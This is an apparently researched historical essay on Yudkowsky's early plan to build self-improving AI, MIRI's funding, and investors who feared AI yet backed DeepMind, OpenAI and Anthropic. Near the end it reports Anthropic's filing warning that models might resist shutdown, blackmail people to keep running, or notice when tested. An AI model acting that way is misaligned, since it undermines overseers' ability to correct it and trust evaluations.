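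Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity* to fellow enthusiasts on 1 January 2000, with a target date of 2010. He proposed building a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person that would redesign itself and so set off the kind of intelligence explosion Good had described (Yudkowsky, 2000). Volunteers would write the core software, and a commercial AI industry would grow up around it. Once a version looked promising, the team would "quietly" rent a supercomputer and run it. He expected the machine to pass through human-level intelligence very quickly and develop nanotechnology within days or weeks. Tiny machines would then spread across the world and disable nuclear weapons, and the world's 150,000 daily deaths would stop.

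In the plan, Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnological war was the most likely cause of human extinction, and that AI had to arrive first to prevent it. This is why he preferred 2005 to 2010 for its arrival. His reasoning resembles the replacement argument, with a race between two technologies, and it made building AI quickly seem cautious.

In the plan, Yudkowsky also wrote that he wanted no interference from politicians, and that supporters should fight attempts to regulate AI, or evade the rules if they passed. If necessary, the project could move to Australia or China. He hoped the leading staff would be believers, partly so that they would not lose their nerve when the time came. In an earlier timeline, *>H: The next 100 months* (1999), he had imagined a press release full of technical babble in which nobody used the word "Singularity". He was about twenty and partly writing for fun,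 but he was proposing to transform everybody's life without telling most of them. He thought the ethics of leaving out "the average guy" was "somewhat moot" because word would get out anyway.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. The institute, now called MIRI, says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

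### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

The first doubt arose in the year of the founding and concerned Brian Atkins, who was providing the money. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls thinking that even if life were meaningless, some people might prefer that the AI not kill them, and that Atkins probably would. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps you out of altruism ought to be doing what they think they are doing. He still believed his theory but thought it had a small hole, and he began to work out how a programmer might give an AI a backup morality in case it found none for itself.

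Yudkowsky's work on friendliness went further than he had intended. He could no longer say that the machine would discover what was right, and had to ask exactly what one would write down. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he treated how to build an intelligent mind and whether it would be benevolent as separate questions. But by his account in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he kept his old strategy and added friendliness as a contingency plan. He gave up the open-source project, but still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money.

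Yudkowsky gave up his old theory in 2002. Emil Gilliam, who had read one of his drafts, suggested that his idea of an AI was suspiciously like a human mind. Yudkowsky dismissed this. He then tried to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced a particular outcome without any thought. As he tells it in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he now had three examples of processes that steer the future into a narrow range of outcomes: human intelligence, natural selection and his imaginary effect. The last two plainly had no morals. He realized that a superintelligence could be a very powerful process of the same kind, and that it would steer towards whatever goal its makers had given it.

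When Eliezer Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have killed everyone for no purpose, turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools such as computers with no programs to run. He decided in late 2002 that he had to stop. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) is mostly about how hard it was to tell other researchers "I'm not ready to write code". He had once warned, as others still did, that anyone who paused for safety would lose to a rival who didn't. He now thought that even the best available project offered no protection if it was still going to fail.

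By 2005 the new view was settled. The institute cancelled Flare, the programming language it was developing for its AI, in 2003. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In 2005 he wrote chapters for a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited.

This story may not be fully reliable. Yudkowsky wrote it years later to teach readers about self-deception, and it reads like a conversion story. He admits that he could not bear to reread his old writing, that he was unsure of the order of events, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. One reader replied that the change had mostly happened about a year earlier. But older documents support the outline. In April 2001, *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001) reported that Yudkowsky had spent the previous eight months on his essay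 about friendly AI. That puts the start of the work in about August 2000, within weeks of the institute's founding.

He changed his mind because he found a mistake in his own argument, which he could in principle have found in 1997. A scruple about a donor, a friend's criticism and an unfinished story led him to it. No machine's behavior played a part, and there is no datable observation to support the explanation that new evidence changed his mind. Contradiction is also a poor explanation, because he held the hope and the fear at different times, apart from a muddled period in 2001 and 2002.

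He knew of the danger in the 1990s, since he replied in his proof to people who said that the machine would wipe out humanity. He reasoned their warning away, much as Samuel did with Wiener's, and his reply committed him to accepting extinction if a superintelligence judged it right. In 2001 and 2002 he knew that friendliness could fail and wanted to press on, and he later wrote that he had constructed arguments for tolerating the risk. By his own description, he accepted it for those two years. He had no working AI, so the danger he created was probably slight.

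MIRI changed its mind again before calling for a halt, this time partly because of what it observed. According to MIRI, its leaders noticed in 2017 how quickly AI was attracting money and making progress, and by 2020 they had become pessimistic about solving alignment in time. They now hold that the only reasonable response is to stop all AI development until somebody has solved alignment.

### Can a very intelligent machine have bad goals?

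The argument that changed Yudkowsky's mind has become central to the debate. Bostrom later named it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a better satellite navigation system will find a faster route to a hospital or to a bank the driver plans to rob, but improving its route-finding will not change which destination it is set to.

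Some philosophers would reject the analogy. They think that any fully rational being could discover moral facts, and that nobody can really grasp such a fact without being motivated by it. If they are right, a superintelligence might become good, as the young Yudkowsky expected. But philosophers have disputed this view for centuries, and it is not obvious that a machine would be rational in the required sense. It might understand what people mean by cruelty, and predict what they would say about it, yet have no motive to avoid it.

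A better objection is that intelligence and goals may not be separate parts of real minds. A reader called Roko raised something like this in the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening*. He said that his own mind was not an optimiser with a fixed aim, and that it would be rash to assume every AI must be one. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not tidy optimisers but thought that the insight still held. I think it does hold as a claim about what is possible, but Roko's point matters more when we ask what is likely. People acquire their values and their knowledge together, and a machine that learned from people might pick up some of both.

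The thesis removes the reason for not worrying about superintelligence. Moravec can no longer assume that his heirs will deserve the inheritance, and Kurzweil has to explain how human values would survive the merger. But the thesis doesn't prove that superintelligence would be dangerous. To conclude that, one must also believe that few goals are compatible with human survival and that builders will probably fail to give a machine one of them, as Yudkowsky does, and that a machine with almost any other goal would have a use for the resources people live on.

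It also leaves open what a worried person should do. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a commenter whom another reader called Shane Legg told Yudkowsky that solving friendliness first was risky because it would take longer than building a powerful AGI. Whoever tried it would probably not be first, the commenter argued, and would miss important things without a concrete design. Legg co-founded DeepMind two years later. The reply was that there is no point in arriving sooner unless you know that the outcome will be good. A less sympathetic reader complained that Yudkowsky's ideas never produced anything testable. That was a fair criticism of both the earlier optimism and the newer fear.

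### What the institute's donors paid for

In April 2001 the institute became a public charity and asked for donations. The Foresight Institute republished the announcement in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. In it, the institute said its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building the first transhuman AI, and mentioned research into "goal architectures for benevolence". Anyone who donated in response knew they were funding an attempt to build a superhuman machine, and had at least a hint that making the machine benevolent would require research.

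American charities state their purpose each year on a tax form. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* tracks how the wording changed:

- **2000–2006:** to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence"
- **2007–2009:** to develop safe and stable AGI, and to support research on AGI and on friendly AI
- **2010–2012:** to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and to improve humanity's chance of surviving future technologies
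- **2013–2015:** to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact and, "as necessary", to build one with humane goals

The first entry, for 2000, was probably written in 2001, since charities file these forms after the year has ended. Yudkowsky was working intensively on Friendly AI by then, which would explain why the entry includes the word "Friendly" even though MIRI says it began by trying to speed up AI development.

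The institute therefore began talking about safety long before it stopped wanting to build AI. In 2008 it gave a grant that helped start OpenCog, an AGI project under Ben Goertzel, then the institute's director of research. By 2010 GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* described the institute's mission as lowering the risks from AI. Yet conversation notes hosted by Open Philanthropy (2011) show that Yudkowsky was still looking for contacts who might help him assemble a team to build a friendly AI.

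The institute also associated with people who did not share its fears. In 2006 it launched an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with Kurzweil. Joshua Fox, a supporter of the institute, complained in *The Singularity Wars* that the speakers talked about whatever futuristic technology interested them. Kurzweil was also listed as a member of the institute's board for several years. According to someone who had seen the minutes, Kurzweil did not know this for most of that time.

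Most of the large donors arrived after Yudkowsky's reversal. Thiel first matched other people's gifts, up to $100,000, in the winter of 2005–2006. Five years later, Tallinn and Edwin Evans together matched gifts up to $125,000. An appeal from the end of 2011, *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, quotes Tallinn as saying he gave because humanity had "only one shot at getting this transition right". MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Thiel's foundation, Tallinn and Evans, but not the Atkinses, among the donors who have given at least $500,000 each.

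This leaves few people who funded the original plan, which was to hurry. Brian and Sabine Atkins were co-founders and must have known that the aim was a superhuman machine. It is much less clear whether they also knew in July 2000 that Yudkowsky, its designer, had an argument for going ahead even if it killed them. Yudkowsky recalls guessing what Brian Atkins would want and does not mention asking him.

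## Why did investors who feared AI pay for the companies that built it?

Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who both funded the Singularity Institute, also bought shares in companies trying to build very powerful AI. So did Elon Musk and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. These *worried investors*, who funded AI companies while saying they feared what those companies might build, supplied much of the earliest money for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

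Tallinn has explained his reasons more fully than the others. He is an Estonian programmer who made his fortune as a founding engineer of Skype. While still working there, he came across Yudkowsky's essays and wrote his own software to put them in order, as he told the physicist and podcaster Stephen Hsu in April 2026. He and Yudkowsky talked for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). Tallinn had been a sceptic but came away convinced that he had to do something about AI.

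### DeepMind

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. Hassabis was a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, and Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. They were looking for money to start a company, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. Hassabis knew that Thiel played chess, so he talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight and held off on pitching the company. Thiel invited them back to present it, and his venture firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million, according to The New York Times.

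In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who was questioning AI researchers for LessWrong, asked Legg how AI compared with other threats. Legg called it his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and thought nobody had a good estimate. He accepted that risk and went on building DeepMind, which was then less than a year old.

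Thiel's view is harder to establish. He donated to the Singularity Institute, so he certainly knew the argument. He later told Vanity Fair about a DeepMind investor who joked, on leaving a meeting, that he ought to shoot Hassabis because it was the last chance to save the human race.

Some accounts name Tallinn and Musk as seed investors in DeepMind alongside Thiel. Tallinn disputes this, saying his fund stayed out of the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Musk met Hassabis in 2012 and invested about $5 million, according to his biographer, Walter Isaacson. The first £1.4 million was therefore Thiel's. Some reports give totals of around $50 million, which cover every round before Google bought DeepMind in January 2014.

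Musk told CNBC that year that he had invested to "keep an eye on" AI, not to make money, because he thought the outcome might be dangerous. Tallinn gave much the same reason. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* reports that he told an Estonian newspaper he tried to invest in AI companies simply to be there and talk to people.

Talking achieved little at DeepMind. Tallinn had a seat on the board, but Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about the company, says the founders did not want to listen to him and didn't. Mallaby's verdict comes from a Wall Street Journal profile of Tallinn, which the Estonian public broadcaster ERR summarised in *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*. Musk tried and failed to stop DeepMind's sale to Google, though the founders did persuade Google to set up an ethics board as a condition of the sale.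 The ethics board met in August 2015 at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and by most accounts never met again. By then Musk had agreed to back a rival.

Hassabis had a plan that could have reassured a worried investor. As Tallinn described it to Hsu, DeepMind would build up a comfortable lead, then stop at some point and use the lead to work on making the technology safe. The plan depended on DeepMind having no close competitors. Tallinn, who had led the first investment in Anthropic, said it stopped working once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed.

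### "Someone other than Google"

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of its founders' emails public. On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk replied within two hours that it was "probably worth a conversation".

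Altman's email is an early statement of the replacement argument, and he gave no reason for thinking that AI was unstoppable. Earlier that year he had called for governments to regulate the technology in his blog posts. In June he sent Musk a fuller plan. The mission would be to build "the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement". Altman suggested a governing group of five: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Moskovitz and himself. If it was unclear how to use the technology for the good of the world, the five would decide. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

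In the same email, Altman advised holding back a letter about regulation until the new laboratory was under way, because he thought more people would support it by then. This may have been good tactics, but it shows that he was willing to start building before he had the rules he still wanted.

Musk has given a more personal reason for OpenAI's existence. He and Google's Larry Page were close friends who used to talk late into the night about AI, and Musk thought Page did not take safety seriously enough. At Musk's birthday party, according to The New York Times, Page described a future in which people merged with machines and many kinds of intelligence competed for resources. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly prefers his own species, and Musk later described this as the last straw.

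The New York Times dates the quarrel to July 2015, after Musk had already approved Altman's plan. Isaacson dates it to 2013, early enough that it could have contributed to Musk's approval. There was probably more than one such argument, and most of the story comes from Musk. The story does fit Altman's choice of words in May, since he was writing to a man who was already worried about Google.

The founders' emails over the next two years are mostly about who would control AI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In its draft announcement, OpenAI wrote of keeping the power of digital intelligence from becoming too concentrated. Altman's blog posts had been about a different danger, a machine indifferent to people. Setting up a second laboratory is a reasonable response to the fear that one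 company will own AI, but a much weaker response to the fear that nobody will be able to control it, because the second laboratory could lose control too.

OpenAI's founders discussed a version of this problem in its first month. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded an email warning him that giving AI research away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading researcher, replied that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that until then he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

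### Musk's money and Musk's control

Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had been planning around $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, so he told Brockman to announce $1 billion. He promised to cover whatever other people did not give, and eventually gave about $38 million.

Musk stopped funding OpenAI because of a dispute about control. By the summer of 2017, Sutskever and Brockman believed that AGI would need far more computing power than a charity could easily afford, and the founders discussed setting up a company. Musk wanted more than half the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew.

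On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk to explain why they were hesitating. They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", but Musk's structure gave him a path to becoming the dictator. They also questioned why Altman cared so much about being chief executive. Both men admitted that planning for success had seemed so presumptuous that "we have not been seriously considering the implications of success". They had also let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They compared themselves to AI experts who ignore safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

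This admission complicates the idea of accepting a risk. The two men had talked about dangerous AI since before the company opened, yet by their own account they negotiated for weeks as though what they were building would never exist. People can know about a danger and agree that it is serious without letting it affect what they do.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he would no longer fund OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. In early 2018 he proposed taking control or folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The others refused, and he left the board. That December he put the chance of OpenAI being relevant compared with Google at "0%. Not 1%", and said it needed billions of dollars a year.

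### Open Philanthropy's grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which gave away money from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy publicly explained that the money would not be the main benefit, which was unusual for a grant of that size. OpenAI already had large pledges, and Open Philanthropy wanted a partnership that would give it some say over how OpenAI handled safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

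The same page disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, also advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. These ties made it harder for anyone at Open Philanthropy to judge the grant impartially, though they don't show that the reasons given for it were insincere.

The partnership was under strain within six months. Shivon Zilis, who advised Musk, reported after talking to Altman in September 2017 that Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan to create a for-profit company. Karnofsky might give much more if OpenAI remained a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had not firmly committed. OpenAI dropped the plan for a while. In March 2019 it set up a company in which the first investors could make up to 100 times their money. The non-profit's board controlled the company, and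 anything above the limit would go to the non-profit.

Karnofsky was on the board at the time, so either he had come to accept the change or he could not prevent it. He may have helped to secure the limit on profits and the board's control. If so, the $30 million bought some influence over the company's form but did not keep it a charity. Moskovitz eventually fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more of a business. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces the New York Times article that describes the break.

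### What the 2026 trial decided

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. The case reached a court in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, where he told the jurors that "it's not OK to steal a charity". AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit for ever and that Musk sued because he could not have sole control.

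Altman testified that he and his colleagues started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". He had a lot to gain from saying this, but Sutskever and Brockman had written much the same thing in 2017, when they were not testifying in court, so it was probably a real motive. Money was also a motive. Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Nobody could have counted on that in 2015, but his and Sutskever's email shows that the hope of a return was already affecting them by 2017.

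On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had to show that he was harmed after a cut-off date, which was August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022 depending on the claim. OpenAI had argued that his direct donations ended in 2017 and that it set up the for-profit company in 2019, as Daniel Schrager reported in the Daily Journal. One of Musk's experts was explaining how he had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to those donations when the clerk interrupted to say there was a verdict. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

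The jurors did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026), so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (Law360, 2026) adds that they never reached the claim against Microsoft. They also did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted badly by hiring its staff away for a rival. Musk said he would appeal, and The Decoder (2026) quotes him insisting that the only question was when the theft took place. The verdict therefore does not prove that OpenAI kept faith with its donors. The court had no reason to ask whether the founders had endangered anybody, because the case was about a charity's assets.

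### Anthropic

Tallinn and Dario Amodei discussed the danger of AI in a phone call with Karnofsky in 2011, ten years before Anthropic existed. The organisation that grew out of GiveWell has published the transcript. According to ERR, Tallinn put his chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in double digits and compared his work to defusing a bomb. Amodei was less sure there was a bomb, and he worried that trying to defuse it might set it off.

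Amodei later joined OpenAI, where he helped lead the work on the language models behind ChatGPT. He left with several colleagues around the end of 2020, partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety, according to people who spoke to Semafor. Tallinn contacted him as soon as he heard. In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million. Estimates of the company's value at the time range from $461 million to $623 million.

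Moskovitz also took part in the round. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* says he invested through Open Philanthropy, but his own words in The New York Times, "Cari and I invested", suggest that the couple used their own money. Some lists of the first investors wrongly include Sam Bankman-Fried, who then headed the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a prominent supporter of work on AI safety. FTX bought about $500 million of non-voting shares in 2022, in a later round of $580 million. Tallinn invested again in that round. Forbes estimates that he put in about $60 million altogether, according to CzechCrunch.

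He knew what could go wrong. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed everyone up. He discussed the investment with Yudkowsky around the time he made it. He says he hesitated because investing would look like approval.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose design for electronic money influenced Bitcoin, had the same fears and declined to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk of extinction. He also expected owning shares to bias him in the company's favour. Tallinn has acknowledged that this is a fair criticism of his own decision to invest, at least if investors should choose as though they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. But he doesn't think the world would obviously be better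 if he had declined.

So Tallinn gave some weight to the case against investing before he went ahead. He is the clearest example of a worried investor who accepted the risk. It is less clear what Moskovitz thought he was accepting. A critic of Anthropic reports that Moskovitz believed the company had a policy of not advancing the most powerful AI. When the critic asked some employees, they said this had been a general strategy for a time and never a promise. If the report is right, Moskovitz helped to fund a greater risk than he had agreed to.

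### A voice inside

The worried investors mainly hoped to influence the companies from within. Tallinn did not take a seat on Anthropic's board. He told Hsu it would have been a conflict of interest and interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. Instead he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined the board and left in 2024. Moskovitz became a board observer, which let him attend meetings but not vote.

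Tallinn was disappointed in the spring of 2023, when Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded did not sign an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The letter asked AI laboratories to pause their most advanced work for six months. Anthropic said it never signed petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor in April, and he complained that people who were worried in private avoided any public step that would address the problem. He still thought Anthropic was far more careful than its rivals, but he was not sure that its staff, or anyone else, should be dealing with such dangerous technology.

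Three years later, Tallinn's influence had shrunk further. In April 2026, Hsu asked him whether he had played a part in Anthropic's decision to hold back a powerful model called Mythos. Tallinn said he had not, at least directly. He said that each stakeholder had less of a voice as the company grew, and that things moved so fast he found it hard to follow them from outside California.

Defenders of the investors can point to the decision itself, which Tallinn called the first serious counterexample to his belief that the companies would not restrain themselves. He also believes that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited to deal with safety concerns. In both cases the company did roughly what he would have wanted. This suggests that an investor's main influence lies in choosing whom to back at the beginning. Once the founders have the money, they may act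 carefully because they are careful people, and the investor has little to do with it. Backing a company is therefore a gamble on a few people's characters, and on their staying the same as the company grows.

### Displacing money that does not care

Tallinn's second argument is that these companies would have found funding anyway, so it might as well come from people who feared AI. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor. In his view, prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start if he hadn't. He thinks Amodei and the other founders did not want investors who cared mainly about profit to have much say in their early strategy.

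This is plausible for the first round. The founders could probably have raised $124 million elsewhere, though Tallinn accepts that having like-minded investors may have helped them to recruit. But a venture capitalist who finds no room at Anthropic can invest in one of its competitors instead. Anthropic also soon needed much more than the worried investors could provide. Google had invested $300 million by early 2023. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it raised more than $80 billion, and the first round was less than 0.2% of that.

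A sympathetic owner may not keep its shares for long. FTX, the exchange that held a stake in Anthropic, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. In 2024 the people winding up FTX sold the stake for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. An Abu Dhabi fund was the largest buyer.

The aim of displacing careless money is also hard to reconcile with the hope of having a voice inside the company. If founders can easily find other investors, a worried investor's money does little harm, because the company would have existed anyway, but the founders also have no need to do what he wants. If they cannot find other investors, he can set conditions, but he is also largely responsible for the company's existence. Tallinn says he made little difference to whether Anthropic got started, which, if true, would help explain why he had trouble steering it.

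### Profits for safety work

The remaining hope was to make money from AI and spend it on making AI safe. Tallinn describes this as roughly his policy, and says that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute have followed something similar. He argues that his giving rises and falls with his wealth, and that the world will need it most if AI advances quickly. Shares in AI companies should be worth most in that case, so people who invest in them should have the most to give when it is most useful.

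This may not have been the plan in 2021. According to NDTV Profit, CNBC's sources said Tallinn did not expect Anthropic to be profitable. But at Anthropic's IPO price, Forbes valued his stake of about 1.15% at $15.6 billion, 260 times what he had put in. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their shares to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, expects the AI companies' share sales to produce tens of billions of dollars for charities whose work is close to the investors' concerns.

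Tallinn had given about $170 million to AI safety by the autumn of 2026, according to ERR. He told Hsu that the world spends less than $1 billion a year on safety research, against about $1 trillion on building AI. His stake alone could pay for at least fifteen years of safety research at that rate. But he cannot sell yet, because early shareholders have to wait several months after a company goes public, and the share price may fall in the meantime. He also thinks the dangerous kind of AI is probably years away, not decades. Much of the money may arrive too late to be useful, and some research takes time however much anyone spends on it.

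Rauno Miljand, who runs Tallinn's investment firm with him, says they win whether Anthropic succeeds or fails. If it does well, he argues, they will have a fortune to spend for humanity's benefit. If it fails and the shares become worthless, he reasons that humanity has probably not reached superintelligence and has gained some extra years.

His description leaves out some ways they could lose. Anthropic might fail because a competitor reached superintelligence first. Or it might succeed commercially and then build a machine that nobody can control, in which case its shares would be very valuable for a short time and then worthless. The investment is a good hedge against AI becoming very powerful while people can still respond, but it offers no protection against the catastrophe that Tallinn invested to prevent.

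Tallinn now works more on changing the rules than on changing the companies. In 2023 he wanted governments to limit the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. By April 2026 he had told Hsu that lobbying American legislators had not achieved much under the current administration, and that he was turning to building public demand for regulation. He prefers not to give a probability of doom, but he said it would be about 80% if he gave up working on the problem. That September, while he was at the United Nations General Assembly in New York explaining the dangers of AI, he said in a statement that we were not taking the threat seriously enough and were taking part in a race to build something that could destroy humanity. By then his firm also held a stake in SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, which competes with Anthropic.

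## What did profit-seeking investors and governments know and accept?

The worried investors supplied very little of the money that has gone into advanced AI. Thiel's first investment in DeepMind, Musk's gifts to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy's grant and Anthropic's first funding round add up to less than $200 million. Microsoft alone has invested $13.8 billion in OpenAI and owns 27% of it, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026, according to its filing to go public, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

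Much of this money came from other technology companies. tportal's *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu?* reports that Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and that a year later Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and the chip-maker Nvidia up to $10 billion. AI companies then raised money on the stock market. SpaceX, which took over Musk's xAI in February 2026, raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Anthropic raised more than $80 billion in November. Not all of SpaceX's $75 billion is for AI, since it also builds rockets, but its capital spending on AI was $12.7 billion in 2025, up from $463 million in 2023 and more than it spent on its rocket and satellite businesses combined.

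Some of these investors expect to make money even if the shares disappoint. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on computing from Amazon by 2036, and $111 billion on computing from Google. Amazon and Google are two of Anthropic's largest backers, but their shares carry no votes, so they have given up the formal power to influence it. Tallinn and Moskovitz, by contrast, had hoped for a say in how Anthropic behaved.

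The best evidence of what Microsoft wanted is an email released in a US antitrust case against Google. In June 2019, a month before Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in AI. The court released the email with long passages blacked out, so it doesn't rule out that people at Microsoft had thought about catastrophe. By May 2023 Scott certainly had, since he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Microsoft continued to fund OpenAI after that.

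### OpenAI's warning to investors

OpenAI was unusually blunt with investors in the terms of its for-profit company. It warned that they could lose everything they put in, that it might never make a profit, and that its mission came before any duty to make one. It said they would be wise to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". According to heise online's *Investments are donations*, OpenAI also published the warning on its website.

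This unusual warning to investors was about money. OpenAI might fail, leaving their stake worthless, or succeed so completely that wealth no longer mattered much. The warning did not mention that the AI might kill them. Investors who read OpenAI's charter would have found its fear of a race without time for safety precautions, and Altman's blog posts were even more explicit. The terms alone show only that investors accepted that they might lose their money and that the mission came before their interests.

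Later investors did not behave much like donors. In two large funding rounds in 2024 and 2025, they reportedly obtained the right to claw back tens of billions of dollars if the non-profit still controlled OpenAI after certain dates. They evidently expected money to still have a role in the future.

Altman once said that OpenAI had limited its investors' returns because a company that built AGI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything of value it could ever reach. He said this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". thezvi quotes the remark in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* to suggest that Altman had since changed his mind. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the limited returns with ordinary shares. Altman said that the old arrangement had suited a world with "one dominant AGI effort", and that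 there were now many. This is a reasonable argument about monopoly, but a world with many AGI companies is also closer to the race that OpenAI worried about in its charter.

### What Anthropic and SpaceX told shareholders

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to list the risks to investors. Anthropic published its list on 26 October 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the list took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing.

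Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it, weaponised it or gave it a high degree of autonomy. It also warned that its models might resist being shut down, or blackmail people to keep running. Because AI now does some of Anthropic's research, progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes an earlier draft in which Anthropic conceded that models may notice when someone is testing them, and that this greatly limits what it can learn about their safety.

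Anthropic also doubts that it could buy enough insurance. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company as writing that a catastrophe might be too large for any single insurer, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry. If so, shareholders could lose their investment in a disaster well short of extinction, and many victims would get no compensation.

Anthropic told its shareholders about loss of control far more clearly than OpenAI told its early investors. But it was careful to attribute the most serious claim, the warning about humanity's existence, to researchers and policymakers, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report based on Politico's. thezvi complains that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic treats alignment mostly as an ordinary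 technical problem. The passages these accounts quote give no probability, although Amodei had earlier put it at 10% to 25%.

The form of the document explains some of this. It lists risks because they could reduce the value of the shares, so Anthropic repeatedly says that a possible disaster could "adversely affect our business". This sounds absurd when the disaster is the end of humanity, but lawyers write about floods and lawsuits in the same way.

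thezvi's most interesting observation concerns the business plan. On his reading, Anthropic intends above all to have its AI improve its own successors, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. This is close to the intelligence explosion that Good described in 1965. An investor who read the whole filing would have learned both that Anthropic was trying to bring about this process and that it might not be able to keep it safe.

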